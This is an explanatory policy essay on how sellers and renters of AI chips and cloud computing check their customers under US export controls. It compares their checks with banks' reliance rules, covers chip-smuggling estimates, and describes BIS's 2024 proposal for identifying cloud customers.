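# Relying on another firm's customer checks when selling or renting AI computing power

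## How AI computing power reaches its users, and what customer checks do

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, and the Californian firm Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful of these chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, enforces the restrictions, which are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A firm that sells the chips, or servers that contain them, therefore needs to know something about its buyers. In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a seller establishes who a customer is, who owns it, and what it will do with the product.

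Many sellers of AI chips or computing power never deal with the end user, the organisation that finally uses them. A server can change hands several times on its way to a data centre. Once it is running, its owner may rent its computing power to a middleman, who rents it out again. Investigating every later customer from scratch would be slow and expensive for each firm along the way, so firms may be tempted to accept a check that another firm has already made. Whether that is safe depends first on which firms could see the customer.

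### From the chip designer to the data centre

Suppose a data-centre company in Southeast Asia wants a server with Nvidia chips. Nvidia designs the chips, and a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) produces them. Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker, which builds the server and sells it to a distributor (a wholesaler). The distributor sells it to a reseller (a firm that buys chips, servers or cloud capacity and sells them on to its own customers), and the reseller sells it to the data-centre company. Real chains are often shorter, since the largest cloud companies can buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker.

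Nvidia sells to the server maker, the server maker to the distributor, and the distributor to the reseller, so only the reseller deals directly with the company that has the data centre. The earlier firms learn about later buyers mostly from purchase orders, delivery addresses and signed statements. The server maker may learn more, because someone has to install and service the machine, and a technician on site can see where it is.

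Nvidia's accounts indicate how much the first firm in the chain knows about who buys its products. In its report for the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026, Nvidia (2026) separates direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who buy its products through the direct ones. Three direct customers brought in 54% of the quarter's $81.6 billion revenue, so Nvidia presumably knows a few buyers very well. It only estimates revenue from indirect customers, using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources.

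Nvidia's revenue figures by country also do not reliably show where its end customers are. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. *Segment Information* (2026), from Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026, attributes $42.3 billion to customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue in that figure came from end customers in the United States and Europe. These are accounting figures, and Nvidia's compliance staff may have better information on particular buyers. But since Nvidia has to estimate where its end customers are, it probably has not vetted all of them itself.

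### From the data centre to the end user

Once the server is in a data centre, customers can use it remotely, so nothing more needs to be shipped. The server's owner may be a giant cloud company, a neocloud (a smaller cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips), or a tenant that keeps its machines in another firm's building. In the last case, the landlord may know little beyond who the tenant is and how much electricity it uses. The usual product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processing, storage or networks and runs its own software on them. Export lawyers use the term remote access, which the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity there.

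When a cloud provider sells through a reseller, it has the reseller's contract and payments, and it can measure how many chips are in use and for how long. The reseller knows who opened an account with it, but that customer may be working for someone else, for instance by training a model under contract. These arrangements are not necessarily suspicious. Nvidia estimates that one AI research company, which it does not name, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. That company is one of the larger users of Nvidia chips, but it ordered that part of its computing from other firms.

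A server maker can check a buyer best before the sale, and it cannot easily take the machine back afterwards. A cloud provider, by contrast, can keep checking customers while they use its machines, and it can close their accounts.

### What a customer check contains

A full check has about six parts, and they age at very different speeds.

| Part of the check | What the seller learns | What makes it out of date |
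|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, address, business licence, line of business | A change of name or business, usually slow |
| Ownership | The parent companies and the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company | A sale of shares |
| List screening | Whether the customer or its owners appear on a government list of restricted parties | A new name on the list |
| End-use certificate | The buyer's signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what | A resale, a move or a new tenant on the machines |
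| Ability to house the equipment | Whether the site has the power, cooling and floor space | Other equipment on the same site, or a removal |
| Later monitoring | Whether the machines are still there, and who uses them | The end of the monitoring |

Ownership matters more for AI chips than for most goods, because the controls depend on where the buyer and its parent are based as well as where the chips are shipped. Under the main chip controls, a Singapore firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing counts as a buyer from China. China is in BIS's Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. In *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig concludes from BIS guidance of May 2026 that an exporter has to find out where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and that knowing the customer's location is not enough.

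The most important list is the Entity List, which names organisations that BIS bars from receiving controlled US items without a licence. A search that finds no match shows only that the customer was not listed that day. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, had been supplying a company that was added to the list in 2020. It kept shipping to that company in 2021 and 2022, through its Korean subsidiary and without a licence. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods, according to BIS's *News and Updates* page. A search made before 2020 would have been accurate at the time but out of date when these goods were shipped.

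The standard for a check can also change. In September 2025 BIS added a requirement for sellers who know that a listed company owns part of a foreign party to the deal. They must work out the percentage owned or, if they can't, get a licence if the rules for that owner require one. Two months later BIS suspended the requirement until 9 November 2026. A seller who approved a customer during the suspension may have had no reason to record a percentage, so a firm that later relies on that approval may not find one in the file.

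An end-use certificate is weaker evidence than the rest because it is mainly a promise about the future from the party with the most reason to make it. Asking where the servers will be housed helps partly, since they cannot run at a site without enough electricity, whatever the certificate states. But enough electricity shows only that the servers could run there, and they could be moved the next month. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, therefore calls for end-user verification after the sale and for compliance to be an ongoing obligation.

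### Reliance in two directions

Reliance means that a firm accepts the result of another firm's check in place of a check it would otherwise have to do itself. The relying firm can be upstream of the checking firm, nearer to the chip designer, or downstream of it, nearer to the end user.

A reseller or cloud provider relies on an upstream firm's checks when it assumes that a customer is acceptable because Nvidia or a server maker has already approved it. The upstream firm may have good information and a large compliance department, but it may have checked something else. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, quotes an account of a broker who was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to verify the installation.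 Epoch AI lists the broker's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions. Another supplier who heard that Nvidia had inspected this customer would have learned something about the installation, but could easily have mistaken the inspection for a judgment on whether the customer was allowed to have the chips.

Reliance runs the other way when a chip seller accepts that a data centre screens its own users. The data centre can see those users better than the seller can, but it also depends on their fees for income. US export rules now include this kind of reliance. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China case by case. One condition in the Federal Register (2026) is that the final recipient run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from gaining remote access. The exporter and BIS then depend on screening by the buyer, whose own trustworthiness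 is in question.

### What a seller may believe under US rules

US export law has long generally allowed sellers to take a customer's word. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the EAR, guidance that goes back to 1996, allows a seller who has seen no red flags to proceed on the information it has received. The seller has no duty to inquire, verify or "go behind" the customer's statements unless the EAR expressly require it. A red flag is a warning sign that obliges a seller to inquire before proceeding. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination.

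A seller that finds a red flag has to ask about the end use, the end user or the destination, and then reassess all the information it has. It may sell if it finds an explanation. Otherwise, it should refrain or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. A seller that goes ahead anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

BIS defines "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include both certainty about a fact and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". It infers such awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog, sums up the standard as the question "What did you really think was happening?" It points out that the same definition has been in the US law against foreign bribery since 1988, where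 it covers companies that pay bribes through agents. The parallel is close, since in both cases a firm would like not to be responsible for a middleman's conduct. BIS also warns against self-blinding, such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use. What one employee knows can count as the knowledge of the whole firm.

A firm's duty to inquire starts from information that comes to it in the normal course of business, so a firm that receives little information has few red flags to resolve. In a long supply chain, each firm can honestly accept the next one's word without anyone having verified it. BIS has closed part of this gap with a red flag for orders where the ultimate owner or user is uncertain, such as a distributor's order for equipment that suppliers normally customise or install for the end user. BIS singles out advanced computing items as goods where a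 seller would typically know who the ultimate owner or user is.

On 13 May 2025 the agency went further for AI chips, with eleven more red flags in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Most concern the buyer's history or address: a customer that never received advanced chips before October 2022, say, or an installation address that nobody will disclose. Two concern data centres directly:

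- The data centre does not or cannot affirm that it has the infrastructure to run the servers, such as power, cooling and space.
- A customer that provides IaaS does not or cannot affirm that its users have no headquarters in China, wherever the customer itself is.

Both depend on what the data centre is willing to affirm. BIS told sellers to request a written attestation about the infrastructure, and described a visit to the site, by the seller or an independent certified auditor, as best practice. It wanted additional scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more. It also suggested that buyers attest that they will pass the EAR's requirements down to their own customers. So from May 2025 a careful chip seller had to ask about users it would never meet, but it could mostly rely on the word of the firm renting to them. That firm would raise a flag if it answered evasively, but not if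 it confidently gave a false answer, unless other evidence exposed it.

The second flag was a warning rather than a ban because renting out computing power was largely outside the rules at the time. WilmerHale recounts that BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user, so the service itself falls outside the EAR. A licence requirement could arise if the seller knew that a Chinese company's model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that BIS changed the default in November 2026 and now expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks.

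### The arithmetic of layered checks

A second check adds protection only to the extent that it catches buyers the first one missed. In a hypothetical example, a thousand prohibited buyers approach a server maker whose check misses 20% of them, so 200 get through. If a reseller then runs its own check, which also misses 20% but whose errors are independent of the server maker's, it stops 160 of the 200. That leaves 40, or 4% of the original thousand. If the reseller instead copies the server maker's answer, all 200 remain, although the file shows two approvals in both cases.

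The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The second check misses 20% of the buyers who fooled the first if the two checks are independent, and all of them if it copies the first. The rate can fall anywhere in between when both firms do honest work but read the same end-use certificate or search the same company database. If the second check misses 60% of the buyers who fooled the first (another invented number), 12% get through both. That is better than the 20% who get through one check, but three times the 4% found by multiplying the two checks' miss rates.

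Smugglers presumably shop around rather than choosing resellers at random, as assumed so far. Suppose there are ten resellers, nine of which miss 5% of prohibited buyers while the tenth misses 50%. If the buyers spread themselves evenly, the average miss rate is (9 × 5% + 50%) / 10 = 9.5%. If they all find the weak reseller, the rate is 50%. Even if the other nine then caught every prohibited buyer who tried them, the average across resellers would fall to 5%, but just as many chips would reach prohibited buyers.

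The risk is higher if a buyer whom one reseller turns away can try the next. Suppose the same ten resellers share no record of refusals and make mistakes independently. If a buyer who should be refused tries all ten, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.95⁹ × 0.5, or about 68%. Even if each reseller missed only 5% of such buyers, 40% of those who tried all ten would get through. A chip designer that relies on its resellers' screening therefore learns little from their average quality. It needs to know how good the worst reseller's screening is and whether resellers tell each other about refusals.

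### How many chips get through

Measured miss rates for real sellers would show which of these pictures is most accurate. The best-known figures are instead estimates of how many chips reached China. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved in chips with the combined computing speed of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

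Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first starts with a database of alleged diversions, drawn from indictments and press investigations, that total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that total comes from the alleged diversion of Supermicro servers and from chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and Epoch AI accepts that the number of Megaspeed chips diverted to China may be zero. It lowers the total to account for false or overstated reports, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling has been detected, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. This assumption, which is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, affects the first estimate more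 than any other. The median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second estimate, based on the grey market inside China, multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). After an allowance for chips that bypass these vendors, the median is about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random draws from each range and blended the results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The blend has a narrower range than either estimate alone, but Epoch AI notes that this is partly because averaging the draws narrows the range.

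Other evidence strongly suggests large-scale smuggling but does not establish how many chips were involved. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and likely unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The shipments explicitly identified in documents are worth far less. C4ADS traced 50 of them through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total, and considers its count almost certainly too low.

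Epoch AI's total excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad, so it cannot be used to judge how well cloud providers screen their users. It also does not show what caused the diversions it covers. A reseller may have copied someone else's approval, a well-prepared buyer may have passed a careful check, an employee may have helped, or a buyer may have signed in good faith and sold the servers a year later. The estimate also does not count the prohibited buyers whom sellers turned away, so it cannot provide a miss rate to replace the invented 20%.

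## Banks: the conditions under which one firm may rely on another's checks

Banks faced the problem of duplicated customer checks long before chip sellers did. A customer with a credit card from one company and a mortgage from its sister company may have to prove their identity twice. More than twenty years ago, banks asked US regulators to let the second firm rely on the first firm's checks, and the regulators agreed, with conditions. Researchers have also measured how often financial firms fail to check their customers, so finance provides some of the failure rates that are missing for AI chips.

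### Three versions of the rule

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Recommendation 17 (FATF, 2012) allows countries to let banks rely on a third party to establish who a customer is, who the beneficial owner is, and what the customer wants the account for. The bank itself must still monitor the account.

The US rule, paragraph (a)(6) of the federal regulation *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (31 CFR 1020.220, eCFR), covers less. A bank may rely on another institution for its customer identification programme, which means collecting and verifying a name, address and identification number, and searching government lists of terrorists. For a company, articles of incorporation or a business licence can be enough. A bank that relied on such a check could learn that a company exists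 without learning who owns it. Other US rules deal with ownership.

The EU's rules on reliance are in its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, 2024/1624, which requires certain firms, called obliged entities, to check their customers. Most firms must apply the regulation from 10 July 2027, and two categories of business from July 2029, under *Entry into force and application* (European Union, 2024). Article 48, *General provisions relating to reliance on other obliged entities* (European Union, 2024), sets out whom a firm may rely on. Article 49, *Process of reliance on another obliged entity* (European Union, 2024), covers the paperwork.

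| | FATF | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a bank may rely on | A third party that someone regulates, supervises or monitors; countries should consider where it is based | A financial institution with a federal regulator and a duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme | Another obliged entity, or a foreign one with equivalent duties and supervision |
| Contract or certificate | None specified | A contract that requires the other firm to certify every year that it has its programme in place and will do the checks | A written agreement on handing over information (an internal procedure can replace it within a corporate group) |
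| Records | Basic information immediately, copies on request without delay | No deadline | Information and copies without delay, and within five working days |
| Who is liable for a bad check | The relying bank | The relying bank, unless its reliance was reasonable and it has the contract and certificates | The relying firm |

Under all three rules, a bank may rely only on a supervised firm. The US rule also requires the customer to have, or be setting up, an account or similar relationship with both institutions.

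### Who answers for a bad check

When a bank relies on another firm's checks, FATF and the EU still hold the bank responsible for anything the other firm misses. US regulators took a different approach, which they explained in the Department of the Treasury's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003). Under the US rule, a bank is not responsible for the other institution's failure if it can show that its reliance was reasonable and that it obtained the contract and certificates. If it fails to meet any condition, the bank remains solely responsible.

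An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose one customer in a thousand is prohibited, and a bank expects to lose $1 million for each one it lets in. Its own check costs $300 per customer and misses 20% of prohibited customers. A partner offers its results for nothing, but misses 60%. Relying on the partner saves $300 and raises the expected loss by

0.001 × (60% − 20%) × $1,000,000 = $400.

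If the bank keeps the liability, it should do its own check. Under the US rule, someone else bears the $400, so the bank saves money by relying, as long as its regulator finds the reliance reasonable.

A bank that knew its partner missed 60% would struggle to call its reliance reasonable. The protection therefore depends partly on what the bank knew, which gives the bank less reason to find out what its partner misses. BIS has the same problem with chip sellers, which is why it warns them against self-blinding.

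There is still a decent case for the US approach. A bank that keeps all the liability may repeat every check, in which case permission to rely saves no work. The US rule also limits reliance to institutions with a federal regulator, and that regulator can examine and penalise a careless checking firm even when the relying bank is protected. Protecting the relying firm looks much harder to defend where the checking firm has no such regulator.

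### Hiring a checker is different

A bank can also outsource its checks by paying a contractor to carry them out under the bank's procedures. This differs from reliance, in which the checking firm normally has its own relationship with the customer and follows its own procedures.

US banks may use a car dealer or mortgage broker as an agent to verify a borrower's identity. The Department of the Treasury distinguishes this from reliance because the bank is ultimately responsible for its agent's compliance, even if the bank acted reasonably. The EU treats a contractor as part of the firm that hires it, and its *Outsourcing* (2024) requires the firm to notify its supervisor before the contractor starts work.

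A server maker that sends a hired investigator to a data centre is outsourcing. The investigator follows the server maker's instructions and need have no stake in the sale. If the server maker instead accepts a reseller's approval of the data centre, it is relying on a firm that earns money when the customer passes. If bank rules applied, a chip seller could not escape responsibility by calling the reseller its contractor, because those rules are stricter about contractors.

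Banks can exchange warnings about customers without relying on each other's checks. The European Union allows firms to form partnerships that share information on higher-risk customers, but a member may not rely solely on that information to meet its duties. It must assess the information before acting on it, and if it then turns the customer away, it must record the source. Chip resellers could share similar warnings about buyers who try one reseller after another until one accepts them. The duty to assess each warning would also partly protect an honest buyer whom the first reseller had refused by mistake.

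### Mossack Fonseca and its missing owners

The Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca left much of its checking to others and often did not collect the results. It set up shell companies, which have no substantial business of their own, for owners it rarely dealt with. Bankers, accountants and lawyers ordered the companies on the owners' behalf. At the time, the British Virgin Islands, the firm's busiest market, allowed its company-formation firms to rely on overseas intermediaries to check who the owners were, according to EuroLatam Lex's *Panama Papers*.

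In March 2016, Mossack Fonseca discovered that someone had copied its files. Two months later, it could not identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands or 75% of its 10,500 in Panama, a total of at least 27,800 companies. These figures come from a second leak, reported in the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*.

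Employees wrote to the intermediaries to ask for the missing documents. One Swiss adviser, who acted for 80 of the companies, answered in March 2017 that her client had disappeared. A right to documents on request is of little use once the intermediary has lost touch with the owner. That is a good reason for FATF to require a bank to obtain the basic information immediately.

Mossack Fonseca's lawyer told reporters that the firm defined its clients as the intermediaries, and that it always knew what it was required to know about the owners. A firm that defines its clients this way can check every one of them and still not know who owns the companies. A chip designer could likewise have complete files on its direct customers without knowing who ends up with its chips. An audit by the Seychelles authorities concluded that the firm's office there had violated six anti-money-laundering laws and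 regulations. One of the firm's directors had written that its reliance on certain third parties might breach Seychelles law.

Mossack Fonseca specialised in confidentiality, so its figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary firms lose track of owners. The owners it could not name were also not necessarily criminals.

### An experiment on 3,773 providers

*Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports a field experiment in which their team posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to buy shell companies. The team searched the web for corporate service providers, the firms that form such companies, and found 3,773. They made 7,466 approaches by email, across 182 countries. In every email they asked about the price, and in nearly every version they also asked which identity documents the provider would need.

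The team randomly chose which email each provider received. Some of the consultants came from countries with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. Others came from countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, or had a profile that should have suggested terrorist financing. Because the assignment was random, the team could attribute differences in the answers to the customer's apparent risk.

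The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the provider asked for a certified or notarised copy of a government photo identity document. Of all the replies, including refusals, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, a later paper by Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), reports 616 offers with no identification required, 1,418 replies that asked for at least some, and 747 refusals. Excluding refusals, about 30% of the replies asked for no identification.

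Most emails went unanswered, and only about 8.7% of all approaches in that breakdown led to an offer without identification. Even at that rate, a buyer who wrote to 25 providers at random would have about a 90% chance of at least one such offer, if providers' answers were independent. Most of the silence was not a polite refusal, because when the team sent a harmless enquiry to international providers that had never replied, 91% ignored that too.

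Providers were not very sensitive to risk. In the international sample, 8.7% of approaches from the low-risk consultants led to an offer that required no identification, compared with 8.9% for the corruption profile and 5.4% for the terrorism profile. Offering providers extra money for confidentiality made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

The results give some support to the legal condition that somebody supervise the checking firm. Findley and colleagues found that several countries that regulate these providers had near-perfect records, while the United States, which did not license them, did badly. Among providers in the US sample that replied, 41.5% asked for no identity documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. However, countries were not assigned their regulations at random, and those that regulate providers may differ in other ways.

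A country's formal rules are a weaker guide to what its providers do. Findley and colleagues compared countries' formal rules in 2010 with providers' behavior and found a correlation they describe as relatively strong, though the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries (r² = 0.17). They found no improvement when they repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of stricter rules, with 10% of approaches leading to an offer without identification. The researchers call the comparison between the two rounds tentative because each used a different pool of providers.

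Supervision also does not guarantee a careful check. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. Although banks have supervisors and large compliance departments, they barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all.

These experiments tested only firms' own checks on their customers, so they indicate the quality of the checks that a relying firm would inherit. The shell-company figures may somewhat overstate the problem, since the researchers asked for offers but did not complete a purchase. Some providers might have demanded documents before completing one.

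### The same conditions for chip resellers and neoclouds

**Supervision** is the condition most clearly missing from the market for AI computing power. Resellers must obey export law, and BIS can investigate and fine them for violations. But a firm generally needs no special licence to become a chip reseller or a neocloud, and no agency routinely examines its customer files as a bank examiner would. The customer identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed for cloud providers in 2024 would bring part of the market closer to banking.

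FATF allows an industry's self-regulatory body, instead of a government agency, to supervise lawyers, dealers in precious metals and some other businesses if the body can make its members comply, keep criminals out and impose sanctions. Neoclouds could in principle set up such a body. A certificate from a private auditor would be easier to arrange, but a field experiment in Gujarat, India, gives reason to doubt auditors chosen and paid by the firms they inspect.

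The US bank rule allows reliance only when both firms have the same customer. Two banks that serve the same person can ask them much the same questions. A server maker's customer, however, is often a distributor, and the eventual user of the chips may have no relationship with the server maker. Reliance along a chip supply chain would therefore often fall outside the rule, even if every firm in the chain had a regulator.

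Correspondent banking is a closer parallel. A correspondent bank holds an account for another bank, often a foreign one, and sometimes that bank's customers can use the account directly. FATF requires the correspondent to satisfy itself that the other bank has checked those customers and can supply the information on request. Before starting the relationship, the correspondent must also assess the other bank's controls, look into its reputation and how well it is supervised, and get approval from senior management. A cloud provider that sells through a reseller is in a similar position, because people it has never met can use its machines. It could already take most of these steps without any new law.

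**A contract and a certificate** are things any reseller or neocloud can sign, and BIS already suggests written attestations for data centres. But the US bank certificate covers the other firm's programme as a whole, so a reseller could truthfully certify that it has a screening programme and still have made a mistake about the one buyer who matters.

**Records.** A neocloud could send its customer files to a chip seller within five working days, as the EU requires of banks. It may not want to, since the seller or another of the seller's customers might compete for the same business. BIS's November 2026 change gives exporters a stronger reason to demand these files. For hardware, the files need to arrive before shipment, while the seller can still refuse.

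FATF and the EU can leave monitoring with the relying bank because it sees the account's transactions. A cloud provider can likewise monitor its own machines, but a chip seller would have to rely on the data centre for monitoring, and these rules do not let a bank rely on another firm for that.

BIS's general guidance lets chip sellers who have seen no red flags rely on what a customer tells them, though it does not give them general immunity from penalties. The US protection for banks that reasonably rely on another bank's checks is similar but stricter, because the other bank must have a supervisor and provide a certificate every year. A chip seller's customer needs neither.

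### Fewer and larger customers

One could object that failures in finance are a poor guide to the compute market, because a bank has far more customers. A shell company sells for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, which leaves the seller little to spend on checking the buyer. By contrast, a thorough $100,000 investigation (an invented figure) would add less than 0.1% to the $120 million order of AI chips that Epoch AI describes. A seller with a few dozen customers of that size could check each one itself, without relying on another firm.

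I think this reply is mostly right about large orders.

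## Cloud resellers and the US rule proposed in 2024

A cloud customer can rent one machine for an afternoon, and no provider will spend $100,000 investigating someone who pays it a few hundred dollars. Cloud providers are therefore in much the same position as banks, with many small customers, some of whom come through resellers.

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, that would have required US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and held them responsible for whether their foreign resellers did the same. BIS appears never to have finalized the rule, but the proposal sets out in unusual detail when a provider may leave the checking to someone else.

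### What a provider sees through a reseller

A cloud provider bills by the chip-hour, so it can measure each customer's use. It also knows how the chips are connected, because large customers specify that when they order, and it can log the network addresses used to access the account. It usually cannot see what the customer is running. Providers promise confidentiality in their contracts, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see customers' data.

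When a reseller holds the account, the name and payments on it are the reseller's, and the network addresses may lead only to the reseller's systems. BIS warned in its proposal that foreign resellers "might not track identity", in which case they could not tell investigators who the customer is.

Volume is probably the provider's best clue, and a reseller blurs that too. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale at which US policy in 2023 started to treat a model as a possible danger. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 40% of that in practice, so the run needs

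10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A provider that sees one customer use 69 million chip-hours has good reason to ask what the customer is training. If a reseller's account uses the same amount, the usage could come from one customer or from 690 customers using 100,000 hours each. An order for a single large cluster with fast connections would point to one customer but would not identify it.

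In August 2024 Reuters reported finding such arrangements in Chinese procurement records. It reviewed more than 50 tender documents from the previous year, in which at least 11 Chinese organisations sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, but went through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which exporters could not ship to China without a licence. Sichuan University bought access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud through a local company. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS but told Reuters it had not done so.

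Amazon replied that it complied with all applicable US laws, which may well be true, since the export rules then mostly did not restrict remote use. Tender documents are also limited evidence. They show what a buyer wanted and sometimes who won the contract, but not how much computing anyone received or whether Amazon could have known who the end users were. The sums were also tiny. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 7,000 chip-hours, about a ten-thousandth of the training run above.

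### Customer checks above a threshold

US policy on cloud customers began as a response to hackers who rented American servers and abandoned them before investigators could catch up. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying the identity of foreign cloud customers.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the idea to AI. They suggested a light check for everyone under the 2021 order, plus a thorough one for customers who use enough computing to train the most capable models. The threshold would be a total number of operations, which a provider can estimate from billed chip-hours without looking at customers' code. They proposed starting at about the level of GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train, so that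 only a handful of customers would face the thorough check.

The provider would set alerts at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the check. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases. Most customers use far less computing than a frontier model needs, and the few who train one generally know in advance that they will need thousands of chips.

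Above the threshold, the provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and check their details against government registries. It would also ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would keep records of refusals as well as approvals, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those on the Entity List or with unexplained funding.

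Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme with the industry, revise the threshold as training methods improved, and impose penalties. In proposing penalties, they were thinking of US banks, which largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

The paper appeared in October 2023. Later that month, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told Commerce to require reports of large training runs by foreign customers and identity checks by foreign resellers. It is hard to establish how much the paper contributed to the order, since Microsoft had already called for KYC checks on AI computing. Heim and Egan (2023) supported the order's initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*,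 a comment to BIS that December.

### The January 2024 proposal, step by step

BIS combined the two orders in its proposal. The proposal covered US cloud providers and US resellers of their services. It left out the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, after several companies and others had argued that including them would exceed the 2021 order. It applied to foreign resellers indirectly, through their contracts with a US provider.

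Each provider would first write a customer identification programme, a document that sets out how it identifies customers and what it does when it can't. For a foreign customer, the programme would have to cover the name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the network addresses used to reach the account. Before opening the account, the provider would have to verify the customer's identity, with documents or by other means, until it had "a reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If it could not form that belief, it might refuse the account, restrict it or close it. Once the provider had verified that a customer and all its owners were American, the remaining duties would no longer apply to that customer.

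The same checks applied to a customer's beneficial owners, which BIS defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer, or who own or control at least 25% of it. If five partners each owned 20% of a company, none would meet the 25% threshold, so the provider would have to work out which of them, if any, had substantial control.

This definition works better for identifying who is behind a hacker's shell company than for applying chip controls, which depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Suppose a Chinese company with thousands of small shareholders opens an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. The provider could record the subsidiary's address and the names of the people who control it without recording where the parent has its headquarters, which is what a chip seller relying on that file would most need to know.

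A foreign reseller would need its own written programme that met the same minimum standard. The US provider would have to collect the programme, give Commerce a copy on request, and refuse to start or continue business with a reseller that had none. Every year the provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated its own programme, and submit forms for its resellers' programmes. It would also list its foreign resellers and report how many customers it had failed to verify. That count could have been useful, though it would have left out failures the provider didn't notice, such as customers with convincing false papers.

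If the provider received evidence that a foreign reseller was not running its programme, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account and report any suspected attacks. It would have 30 days to end the relationship once it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem. "Knew" had the same broad meaning as in the EAR, so it would be enough for the provider to be aware of a high probability that the problem remained.

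| Duty of the US provider | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Give Commerce a foreign reseller's written programme | 10 calendar days after a request |
| Report a large training run by a foreign customer | 15 calendar days |
| Pass on a foreign reseller's report of such a run | 30 calendar days after the transaction |
| Drop a reseller that it knows has not fixed its failings | 30 calendar days |
| Certify the customer identification programme | Every year |
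| Keep identity records | Two years after the account closes or its last use |

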